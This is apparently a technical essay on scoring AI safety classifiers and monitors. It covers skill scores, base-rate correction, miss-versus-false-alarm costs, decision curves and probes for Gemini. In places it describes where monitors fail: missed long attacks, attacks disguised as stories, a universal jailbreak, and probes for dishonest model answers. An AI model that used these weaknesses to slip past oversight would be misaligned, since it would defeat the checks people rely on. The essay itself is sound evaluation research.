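Turning a proper score into a skill score can make it improper. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that this happens when evaluators take the base rate from the sample they are scoring, because the skill score's denominator then depends on the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of ten independent cases has a 20% chance of being harmful. Her expected Brier skill is highest if she states 18.6%, excluding samples where all cases are harmful or all are harmless, for which the score is undefined. Lower probabilities do better in samples with a single harmful case, and errors in those samples count for more because the denominator is small. The incentive to understate disappears as the sample grows, or if the base rate comes from other data.

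Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that a proper score cannot be equitable if it is an average over individual cases. If 0.1% of cases are harmful, a strictly proper score must give a constant forecast of 0.1% a better result than any other constant forecast, while an equitable score must give all constant forecasts the same result. Under the Brier score, always forecasting 1% has a skill of −0.08 and always forecasting 50% has a skill of −249, although neither forecast contains any information about individual cases.

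Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important than equitability. They would give up equitability when scoring probability forecasts, but not when scoring yes-or-no forecasts. They suggest either asking whether a forecaster beats the best uninformed forecast, or dropping the word "skill" and comparing scores directly.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues against using the skill form at all because it is biased in small samples. In his simplest example, two forecasters have errors of the same typical size, so neither is more skilled. Yet the expected skill score for mean squared error is −2/(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of forecasts, which gives −0.25 for 10 forecasts and −0.02 for 100. He also found bias in simulations with the skill forms of the Brier and logarithmic scores, but none in the plain difference between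 two average scores.

He also argues that the denominator assumes perfect forecasts, which nobody can make. A student and an attacker may send the same chemistry question word for word, and a monitor that reads only the message cannot be right about both. A logarithmic skill of 0.56 therefore doesn't mean that a better monitor could close the remaining 44% of the gap. Differences in the logarithmic score can be interpreted without this denominator, because with base-2 logarithms they measure information in bits. The recalibrated monitor gains 0.0064 bits per interaction over climatology, or 6.4 bits per harmful interaction.

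The bias is a good reason to distrust skill scores based on a handful of harmful cases, but plain differences between scores are hard to interpret when harm is rare. The monitor's Brier score is 0.000088 better than climatology's, which looks negligible, but even a perfect monitor's score would be only 0.000999 better. If developers publish both average scores, the uncertainty of the difference and the base rate, readers can calculate the skill themselves.

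### Scoring only the harmful cases

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that scoring probabilities only on harmful cases rewards forecasters who exaggerate risk. Evaluators may be tempted to score this way because harmless cases are so numerous. The paper describes a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, about a third of whose variance was predictable. An ideal forecaster and an "extremist" both knew the predictable part, but the extremist added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

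| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always states the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. This effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. The ideal forecaster did best on the extreme outcomes too when she could predict most of the variation.

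Inquiries after an incident create the same incentive if investigators check only whether the monitor raised an alarm. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that forecasters can exaggerate without penalty as long as nobody checks their forecasts on uneventful days. It adds that even sorting the forecasts by outcome and evaluating each group separately biases the results. Lerch and colleagues say that grouping forecasts by stated probability is safe. For example, an evaluator can check whether 9% of the cases given a 9% probability were harmful.

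Giving harmful cases extra weight causes a milder version of the problem. If each harmful case counts *w* times as much as a harmless one, a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* gets the best expected score by stating

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

At a base rate of 0.1%, weighting each harmful message by 999 gives the two classes equal influence on the score. A classifier then gets the best expected score by reporting a 91% probability for a message that has a 1% chance of being harmful.

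Lerch and colleagues describe weighted scores that stay proper because they emphasise part of the forecast range instead of particular outcomes. The ideal forecaster again ranked first under these scores. But in most of the simulations, statistical tests based on them were no better at identifying the right forecaster than tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score. The weighted scores suit forecasts of a quantity, such as the severity of harm, more than yes-or-no verdicts.

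### Balanced training data and Bayes' rule

Developers often train classifiers on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, or give the harmful ones extra weight. Either method distorts the classifier's probabilities in the way just described, because the classifier learns how likely harm is in the altered data. The distortion may leave the ranking of cases unchanged, so the AUC may not show it.

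Bayes' rule provides a correction. The odds that a case is harmful are the product of two factors: the odds before anyone reads it, and how much likelier its content is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Changing the mix of cases alters only the first factor. If *t* is the harmful share in the training data and *b* is the base rate in live traffic, then

live odds = stated odds × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] / [*t*/(1 − *t*)]

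After balanced training, an output of 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. At a live base rate of 0.1%, the corrected odds are 99 to 999, a probability of 9.0%. The same correction turns an output of 1% into 0.001%. These are the frequencies in the one-million example, so the correction alone would have raised the monitor's Brier skill from −8.9 to 0.09.

| Stated after balanced training | Corrected for a base rate of 1% | Corrected for a base rate of 0.1% |
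|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 91% |

The last three rows show that tiny differences near the top of the scale become large in live traffic. A classifier that states 99.9% when 99% would be right is off by less than one percentage point on balanced data, but by 41 points in live traffic. The correction also assumes that the harmful and harmless cases in training each resemble those in live traffic, which new kinds of attack make false. The operator still has to estimate the live base rate as well.

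This correction is especially simple for LLaDA-Guard, a classifier that Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built in *Safety Reconstructed*. It estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and its score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. They trained it on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe, and convert the score to a probability by assuming that unsafe and safe texts are equally common, though they note that the true ratio is often unknown in practice. An operator who expected 0.1% of texts to be unsafe would subtract ln 999, or about 6.9, from every score before converting it.

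### How well calibrated are current classifiers?

Most studies report the **expected calibration error**. To compute it, evaluators group verdicts by the classifier's confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. This error does not measure skill, because a forecaster who states the base rate for every case has an error of zero in the long run.

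*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration error of nine classifiers on 12 datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. Several classifiers, including WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

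The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted on separate data. Liu and colleagues fitted the constant on one dataset and applied it to the others. The scaling changed the average error on prompts by at most 2.2 percentage points and made MD-Judge worse on replies. Temperature scaling also cannot correct for a new base rate, because it moves every probability towards 50% or away from it, whereas the base-rate correction raises them all or lowers them all.

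Classifiers that write out their reasoning are harder to recalibrate. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared a reasoning classifier for text and images with his own ResponseGuard, which gives a probability directly. ResponseGuard's calibration error was 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature lowered it to 1.5%. For the reasoning classifier, 99.8% of scores were 0 or 1, so recalibration could do little more than assign a new probability to each of its two verdicts. Excluding the half of cases with the least certain scores lowered ResponseGuard's error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.

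A poorly calibrated classifier can refer too many cases to a person or a stronger model. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a classifier that decides a case only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and refers the rest. A version trained without a calibration step still had a high F1 on the cases it decided, but it would have referred most cases.

Lek and colleagues published Brier and logarithmic scores for 13 classifiers, averaged over seven datasets, but no constant baseline. We can estimate one by predicting each dataset's own base rate for every example in it, which avoids the inflated skill that pooling the datasets produces. Liu and colleagues list the harmful shares of five of the datasets, and a sixth is entirely harmless. Those figures don't include the seventh dataset's share, so we estimate that the baseline's average Brier score is between 0.15 and 0.19 and its average logarithmic score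 is between 0.44 and 0.54.

| Classifier | Calibration error | Brier score | Estimated Brier skill | Logarithmic score | Estimated logarithmic skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.48 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 1.69 | −2.8 to −2.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 0.166 | −0.09 to 0.12 | 0.51 | −0.16 to 0.05 |

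The baseline is hard to beat because it uses base rates that the classifiers were not given. Llama Guard 4 still beats it on the Brier score but does far worse on the logarithmic score. Very confident mistakes would produce this pattern. Giving a harmful case a 0.1% probability of being harmful, instead of 5%, raises the Brier penalty only from 0.90 to 1.00 but more than doubles the logarithmic penalty, from 3.0 to 6.9.

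In the five datasets where the shares of both classes are known, between 13% and 55% of cases are harmful. Good calibration on these datasets doesn't imply good calibration on live traffic with a base rate of 0.1%. Even LLaDA-Guard's scores would greatly overstate the risk there until the operator corrected them.

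## When misses and false alarms cost different amounts

In the one-million example, the monitor raises 9,990 false alarms to catch 990 harmful interactions. It is less accurate than never flagging anything, because accuracy gives all errors equal weight. But helping someone build a weapon may do much more harm than blocking a student's homework question. To decide whether the monitor is worth using, an operator has to judge how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

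### Break-even points

Suppose a miss costs as much as *M* false alarms. With one false alarm as the unit, the total costs are:

- **The classifier:** *M* × misses + false alarms
- **Never flagging:** *M* × harmful cases
- **Always flagging:** 1 × harmless cases

The baseline is whichever constant rule is cheaper, and

relative value = 1 − (cost of the classifier) / (cost of the cheaper constant rule)

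A relative value of 1 means no errors, and 0 means no saving. CAWCR describes relative value as a skill score for expected expense.

Of Finley's 100 warnings, 28 were followed by tornadoes and 72 were false alarms, so his forecasts were better than never warning if *M* is above 72/28, or 2.6. Compared with warning every time, he missed 23 tornadoes but avoided 2,680 false alarms, so his forecasts were better if *M* is below 2,680/23, or 117. They therefore helped anyone for whom a missed tornado was between 2.6 and 117 times as bad as a false alarm.

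The monitor in the one-million example beats never flagging if *M* exceeds 9,990/990, or 10.1. It beats always flagging if *M* is below 989,010/10, or 98,901.

These limits follow from a rule about single cases. If a case has a probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it costs 1 − *p* on average and letting it through costs *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > 1/(*M* + 1)

At *M* = 10.1 this threshold is 9.0%, equal to the monitor's precision. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that any classifier beats never flagging exactly when its precision exceeds the threshold, and beats always flagging exactly when the harmful share of the cases it lets through is below the threshold. For the monitor, that share is about 1 in 99,000.

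The limits depend on the base rate because precision does. If harmful interactions became ten times rarer, the monitor would beat never flagging only if *M* were above 101.

### Relative value for different operators

The table compares the monitor with the strict one from the discussion of skill scores. The strict monitor catches 90% of harmful interactions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| *M* | Cheaper constant rule | Relative value of the monitor (99%, 1%) | Relative value of the strict monitor (90%, 0.1%) |
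|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never flag | −9.0 | −0.10 |
| 10 | Never flag | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| 20 | Never flag | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 100 | Never flag | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 999 | Equal | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | Always flag | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | Always flag | −0.01 | −9.0 |

The strict monitor is better when *M* is below about 100, and the first monitor is better when *M* is above that. Peirce's score is higher for the first monitor (0.98 against 0.90) and Heidke's is higher for the strict one (0.62 against 0.16), so each score ranks the monitors correctly for some operators and incorrectly for others.

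Relative value peaks at *M* = 999, where the two constant rules cost the same. At that point, the classifier's errors use up a share of the possible saving equal to the miss rate plus the false alarm rate. The remaining share equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is Peirce's score. A developer who reports only Peirce's score therefore reports the value to the operator who benefits most.

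Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model and trace it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. The meteorologist David Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes a user who can pay a cost *C* for protection or risk a loss *L*. The ratio *C*/*L* corresponds to 1/(*M* + 1). He lists ratios from a few studies of real decisions:

| Decision | *C*/*L* | Equivalent *M* |
|---|---|---|
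| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 | 7 |
| Loading fuel on aircraft | 0.01 to 0.12 | 7 to 99 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02 to 0.05 | 19 to 49 |
| Drying raisins | 0.03 | 32 |

All of these fall within the range in which Finley's forecasts had value. None is near 1, the value that accuracy assumes.

### The best naive rule depends on *M*

Briggs and Ruppert point out in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations* that the best naive rule depends on both the base rate and the loss from each kind of error. If a miss causes *M* times the loss of a false alarm, a forecaster with no information about individual cases should always predict the event when its base rate exceeds 1/(*M* + 1) and never predict it otherwise.

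They applied this to 63 days of rain forecasts for New York City in the winter of 2000–01, when it rained on 32% of days. The National Weather Service's next-day forecasts had value for most users. Accuweather's forecasts for 14 days ahead had none, because the best constant rule would have served users better whatever their losses.

The best naive rule may also use the previous outcome. In Briggs and Ruppert's data for Oklahoma City, it rained on 27% of days after a wet day and 19% of days after a dry one. By their reasoning, a user with an *M* below 2.7 should never expect rain, and one with an *M* above 4.3 should always expect it. Persistence, which predicts the same outcome as the day before, is the best naive rule only between those values.

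The range can be much wider for a safety classifier. In the earlier example of repeat offenders, 30% of messages were harmful when the account's previous message was harmful, compared with 0.07% of other messages. So repeating the last verdict is the best naive rule for any *M* between 2.3 and about 1,400. With this rule as the baseline, the monitor breaks even at an *M* of 13.5 instead of 10.1, and its value at *M* = 20 drops from 0.49 to 0.31.

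### Probabilities let each user choose a threshold

A yes-or-no flag gives every user the same threshold. Richardson shows the effect of this using forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in a day. A single run of the European weather model gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. An ensemble, which turns many runs of the model into a probability, was more valuable to every user because each could choose the probability at which to act.

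Well-calibrated probabilities also protect users from bad advice. An operator with an *M* of 1 who obeys all of the monitor's flags gets a relative value of −9. If the monitor reports a 9.0% chance of harm instead, the operator will ignore it and get a value of 0. Hoessly cites a proof that decisions based on calibrated probabilities are, on average, never worse than always acting or never acting. Overstated probabilities mostly hurt users with a low *M*, who act on cases they should ignore, while understated ones mostly hurt users with a high *M*.

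The cost-loss model also explains why the Brier and logarithmic scores disagreed so much about this monitor. Both average a user's costs over all possible thresholds, and Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, bring together older proofs of how much weight each threshold gets:

- **The Brier score** weights all thresholds between 0% and 100% equally, apart from a constant factor. Half of the weight therefore goes to users who think a false alarm is worse than a miss, and 91% goes to users with an *M* below 10.1, who should ignore this monitor. That is why its Brier skill is only 0.09 after recalibration.
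- **The logarithmic score** gives the same weight to every tenfold range of *M*, so the range from 100 to 1,000 counts as much as the range from 1 to 10. The monitor's logarithmic skill is 0.56.

Richardson found a similar contrast in forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions. The forecasts had a Brier skill score of 0.06, but the user who benefited most got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

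Assel and others objected in 2017 that the Brier score covers thresholds no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues accept the objection and offer a version that averages over a chosen range of thresholds. The evaluator raises every probability below the range to its lower limit, lowers every probability above the range to its upper limit, calculates the Brier score, and subtracts the score perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment. For an operator who is sure only that *M* lies between 20 and 200, the range is 0.5% to 4.8%. By this measure, the recalibrated monitor has a skill of 0.72 against climatology.

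Restricting the range of thresholds can change which classifier scores best. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer, for deciding who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Guidelines and studies have put the threshold for treatment at 1.66%, 2% or 3%, equivalent to an *M* between 32 and 59. One model, tuned for a 2% threshold, had by far the worst overall Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three), but between 1.66% and 3% it had the lowest loss from misses and false alarms.

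Few machine-learning researchers evaluate classifiers this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At the two conferences not about health, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, and fewer than 15% used the Brier or logarithmic score.

### Decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers use a close relative of relative value called **net benefit**. In the terms used here, for *n* cases,

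net benefit = hits/*n* − false alarms/(*n* × *M*)

With an *M* of 100, the monitor's 990 hits and 9,990 false alarms give a net benefit of 990 − 9,990/100, or about 890 per million interactions. This is equivalent to catching 890 harmful interactions with no false alarms. Never flagging has a net benefit of 0, and always flagging has a net benefit of 1,000 − 999,000/100, or −8,990 per million. Dividing 890 by the 1,000 harmful interactions gives the relative value of 0.89.

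A **decision curve**, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit against the threshold for the model, for always flagging and for never flagging. It therefore includes the baselines that evaluations of safety classifiers often omit. When harm is rare, though, the curves lie so close to zero that they are hard to read. Hoessly suggests also plotting precision against the threshold, since the model beats never flagging wherever its precision is higher than the threshold.

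In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures and recommended reporting net benefit with a decision curve, along with the AUC and two plots of the probabilities. They tested whether correct probabilities get the best expected score on each measure, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both tests.

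They also criticise two common ways of choosing a threshold. One is to maximise Peirce's score, which implicitly sets *M* to the value at which the constant rules perform equally well (999 in the one-million example). The other is to require a minimum detection rate, such as 90% of cancers, which can imply very different values of *M* depending on the base rate and the false alarm rate. A fixed limit on false alarms has the same drawback.

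Decision curves do not supply the value of *M*. Hoessly warns that net benefit is arbitrary if the threshold is not based on the real harms and benefits of a specific action.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built the costs of errors into the main measure of their study of cyberattack prompts. The nine test sets contained three kinds of prompt:

- **Ordinary traffic**, in a set of short coding prompts and a set of very long ones, averaging over 900,000 tokens.
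- **Hard negatives**, which are harmless but resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. One set contained single prompts and the other longer conversations.
- **Attacks**, in five sets: short prompts, long prompts, conversations that gradually turn malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

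The published totals match this formula:

weighted error = (50 × average false alarm rate on ordinary traffic + 2 × average false alarm rate on hard negatives + 5 × average miss rate) / 57

The researchers trained each probe design 100 times on short prompts, set the thresholds to minimise the weighted error on separate validation data, and kept the run that did best there. They gave the most weight to ordinary traffic because real attacks are very rare.

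Long prompts were the main difficulty. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks. A standard attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. The design the researchers selected, which calculates weighted averages over short stretches of text and reports the highest, missed only 3%. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

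No design was best on every test set. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks disguised as stories, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

### The missing baseline

The main results omit a classifier that never flags anything, but we can calculate its weighted error from the weights. It raises no false alarms and misses every attack, so its weighted error is 5/57, or 8.8%. Always flagging would give 52/57, or 91%. We calculated the last column below ourselves.

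| Classifier | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Misses, long attacks | Weighted error | Skill over never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% | 0.77 |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% | 0.70 |
| Standard attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% | 0.60 |
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% | 0.30 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% | 0.02 |
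| Never flag | 0% | 100% | 8.77% | 0 |
| Worst probe listed | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.14% | −3.3 |

The best classifiers reduce weighted error by about three-quarters compared with never flagging. A weighted error of 6.18% is only 30% lower than that baseline, though it looks low on a scale from 0 to 100%. Of the 16 classifiers listed, two do worse than never flagging and one does only slightly better. All three catch nearly every long attack but flag too many long ordinary prompts.

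The formula printed in the paper seems to apply the weights to each of the nine test sets separately. Under that reading, never flagging would score 19.4%, but the other totals would not match the published ones. The version above reproduces the published totals, both here and in an appendix that uses other weights.

The differences between the best classifiers are small. The test has only 812 long ordinary prompts, and each false alarm on one of them adds about 0.05 percentage points to the weighted error. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the selected probe is equivalent to 11 such false alarms.

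It may look as if the researchers considered a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If we ignore the hard negatives, the implied *M* is

*M* = (5/50) × (harmless prompts / harmful prompts)

*M* is about 100 at a base rate of 0.1%, meaning a miss is treated as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 10 at a base rate of 1%. The study does not state a base rate, so the same weights could correspond to very different views about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm.

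The appendix repeats the comparison with a weight of 1 instead of 5 for misses, which implies an *M* of about 20 at a base rate of 0.1%. Never flagging then scores 1/53, or 1.9%, and beats 5 of the 15 classifiers listed. The selected probe now ranks above Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a skill of 0.53 compared to 0.30. One reason is that the researchers could choose a new threshold for the probe, but not for Gemini, which was prompted and gives a fixed verdict.

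### Cascades

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score to decide which prompts go on to a language model. To set them, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model, then gradually reassign prompts from both ends of the probe's scale to the probe alone. At each step, they choose the change that adds the least weighted error per language model call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. The error is therefore lowest when the language model receives only a small share of the prompts, and sending it more increases both error and cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, although most of the error bars overlap.

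Choosing at random between two sets of thresholds sometimes gives a better trade-off than either set. The researchers advise against random selection for blocking misuse, since an attacker could resend a prompt until it happened to get through.

The right cascade also depends on *M*. As an invented example, suppose a language model rereads the 10,980 interactions that the monitor flagged, and clears 90% of the false alarms but also 10% of the hits. False alarms fall from 9,990 to 999, and misses rise from 10 to 109. The second stage avoids 8,991 false alarms but adds 99 misses, so even if it is free to run, it is worth having only if *M* is below about 91. An operator with a higher *M* should also send the language model some of the interactions that the monitor let through.

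The uncertain cases are those with a probability near 1/(*M* + 1), which is about 1% when *M* is 100. A cascade that refers only cases near 50% would use its second stage on interactions that the operator should flag anyway.

### Who sets *M*?

In the Gemini study, the developers set the weights partly in response to results. They first gave misses a weight of 1, but the classifiers missed far too many attacks, so the developers raised the weight to 5. They disclose the change and publish both sets of results. They also decided that occasional false alarms on hard negatives were acceptable. Security professionals and students, who send many of these prompts, might disagree.

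Medicine has a more open procedure for such disputes. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from medical reasons, not from maximising a statistic. Their example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual threshold of 10% means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needed. Clinicians in different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, or an *M* from 19 to 1.5. Researchers can report net benefit over this whole range instead of choosing one threshold.

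Disagreement about AI misuse may cover a much wider range, because nobody knows how often a missed request leads to real harm. Richardson's general version of the cost-loss model helps to break the problem down. It counts only the part of the loss that acting would prevent:

*M* = (cost of a miss − cost of a hit) / (cost of a false alarm − cost of a correct rejection)

A hit does not prevent the harm if the attacker gets the same help elsewhere. Suppose one missed request in 10,000 leads to a harm as bad as 50 million false alarms. The average miss is then as bad as 5,000 false alarms. If half of the attackers would still succeed after being blocked, blocking prevents only half of that harm on average, and *M* is 2,500.

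Each of these invented inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but that may not change the decision. For any *M* between 250 and 25,000, the monitor in the one-million example has a relative value of at least 0.74 and beats the strict monitor, so people who disagree about *M* within this range can still agree on which monitor to use. The disagreement matters if some put *M* below 100, where the strict monitor is better, or above 98,901, where blocking everything is better than using either monitor.

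The upper limit matters for catastrophic harms. Someone who believes a single miss is as bad as a million false alarms should not accept this monitor, despite its 99% detection rate. By that standard, blocking the whole category of requests would be better than using the monitor until the harmful share of the interactions it lets through fell below one in a million. Always flagging is a realistic option here, since a developer can withhold a capability or restrict it to selected customers.

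Average costs may also understate how much people want to avoid a disaster. Richardson notes that risk-averse users, who are probably the majority, will protect themselves at lower probabilities of harm than a simple comparison of costs suggests. He suggests asking users about their preferences directly. An evaluator could ask an official what probability of harm would make them indifferent between blocking a request and allowing it. An answer of 1 in 500 gives an *M* of 499 without requiring the official to put a value on the harm.

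### What a false alarm costs

The safety evaluations discussed so far report how often false alarms happen, but none measures the cost of one. The Gemini weights reflect the researchers' judgement rather than data on users or reviewers.

How bad a false alarm is for the user depends on what happens after the flag. When Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 flag a request, it goes to a weaker model, so a user with a harmless question may still get a useful answer. Refusing the request is worse for the user, and suspending the account is worse still. If a miss does the same harm in each case, *M* is highest for the mildest response. An operator can therefore use one monitor with several thresholds, diverting requests at a low probability of harm and suspending accounts only at a high one.

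The main burden on reviewers is time. If checking a flag takes two minutes, the monitor's 10,980 flags take 366 hours, or about 22 minutes for each harmful interaction found. The harm done by each false alarm is also unlikely to stay constant, although the model assumes it does. If reviewers lose trust in an alarm that is usually wrong, as Axelsson expected, each extra false alarm makes them more likely to dismiss a real one.

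When a team's working hours are fixed, reading one flag means leaving another unread. Suppose the reviewers can check 2,000 flags. If the monitor gives only yes-or-no verdicts, they have to pick flags at random and will find about 180 harmful interactions. A monitor that ranks its flags could help them find many more. Flores and colleagues show that when the number of flags is fixed, the monitor with the highest precision among those flags is best for any *M*. The operator can then choose between monitors without deciding how bad a miss is, but still needs *M* to decide how many reviewers to hire.

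## Measuring skill on live traffic

A skill score from a test applies to live traffic only if the classifier's detection and false alarm rates stay the same and the operator knows the base rate. Many tests have too few cases to measure the detection and false alarm rates precisely, and live traffic is unlabeled. Users may also change what they send once a classifier starts blocking them.

### What an error-free test can rule out

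If a classifier misses a share *m* of harmful cases, its chance of catching all of *n* independent harmful cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, so when a test finds no misses, evaluators usually treat 3/*n* as the highest plausible miss rate. A classifier that catches all 100 attacks in a test could still miss about 3% of similar attacks.

The same limit applies to false alarms, where small rates matter more. The table assumes a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a classifier that catches every harmful case.

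| Harmless cases tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false alarm rate | Lowest plausible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 91% |

Harmless cases are easy to collect because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. An operator can estimate the false-positive rate by running the classifier on 30,000 random messages and reading only the few it flags. Real attacks are much harder to find, so the detection rate is usually less certain.

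The 3/*n* limit also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to look for a "universal" jailbreak, one that would make the model answer all eight dangerous questions in a set in detail. The testers found none in 569,000 attempts against one version of the group's classifiers. Experts outside that programme later found one, using considerable effort and automated tools.

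### Bootstrapping the difference from a baseline

To claim added value, a developer needs a margin of error for the *difference* between the classifier and the baseline. Suppose both run on the same 100 harmful cases, at the same false alarm rate:

| | Baseline catches | Baseline misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier catches** | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| **Classifier misses** | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The classifier leads by 8 percentage points, which is a skill of 8/24, or 0.33. A bootstrap estimates how much that lead could vary by chance:

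1. Draw 100 cases at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both detection rates on the drawn cases and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Here the range for the difference is about −1 to 17 points, so the test does not quite establish that the classifier is better. The range for the skill score is from just below 0 to almost 0.6. If the evaluator drew separate cases for the classifier and the baseline, the range for the difference would widen to about −3 to 19 points. Keeping the pairs together removes the variation from drawing easy or hard cases, which affects the classifier and the baseline alike.

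This works only if the cases are independent. If 20 accounts each sent five of the messages, and the classifiers treat all messages from an account alike, the true range is more than twice as wide as the calculated one. The evaluator should then redraw whole accounts rather than single messages. A bootstrap also fails when a test contains no errors, because every redrawn sample will contain none either and the range will shrink to a single point. In that case, the 3/*n* limit is a better guide. Skill scores are also biased in small samples, so it is safer to report the plain difference beside them.

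### Probes trained on a handful of examples

Harmful cases may be too rare even for training. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked whether many examples of normal behaviour can make up for having very few examples of misbehaviour. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise spam in the Enron-Spam email collection, and on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to contradict its beliefs.

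Each probe learned from a small number of positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) and either an equal number of negative examples or a large fixed set of them (1,750 legitimate emails or 340 honest answers). The table shows what the large set added, averaged over the five probe designs with the highest AUC.

| Test | Positive examples in training | Change in AUC | Change in detection rate at 1% false alarms |
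|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Enron-Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Doubling the number of positive examples with spam written by GPT-4o mini also raised the detection rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples made the probes worse, possibly because the probes learned the style of the generated text.

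The results support a narrower claim than the one in the title. Extra negative examples help when positive examples are very scarce and the test data resembles the training data. On text messages, the extra negatives lowered the detection rate. The researchers warn that spam is a simple concept for current models and that success in detecting it does not guarantee detection of new and complex misbehaviour.

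The study also compares probes only with other probes. To test what the model "knows", the researchers kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when they asked it directly. Asking Gemma the same question would therefore score 100% on this test, and no probe could show any skill over that baseline. Half of the test cases were positive, so the results are little help in estimating precision in live traffic.

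A developer with only three examples of misbehaviour could perhaps train a probe on them, but could not measure how well it worked. Even if the developer saved all three for testing and the probe caught every one, its miss rate could be as high as 63%.

### Misses that nobody sees

If reviewers read only the cases that a classifier flags, as they did for Bielik Guard, the classifier's detection rate remains unknown. Auditing some of the unflagged cases as well would help estimate it.

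In the one-million example, the monitor left 989,020 interactions unflagged, 10 of them harmful. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged interactions would find 0.1 misses on average, so it would most likely find none. At two minutes per interaction, the audit would take 333 hours.

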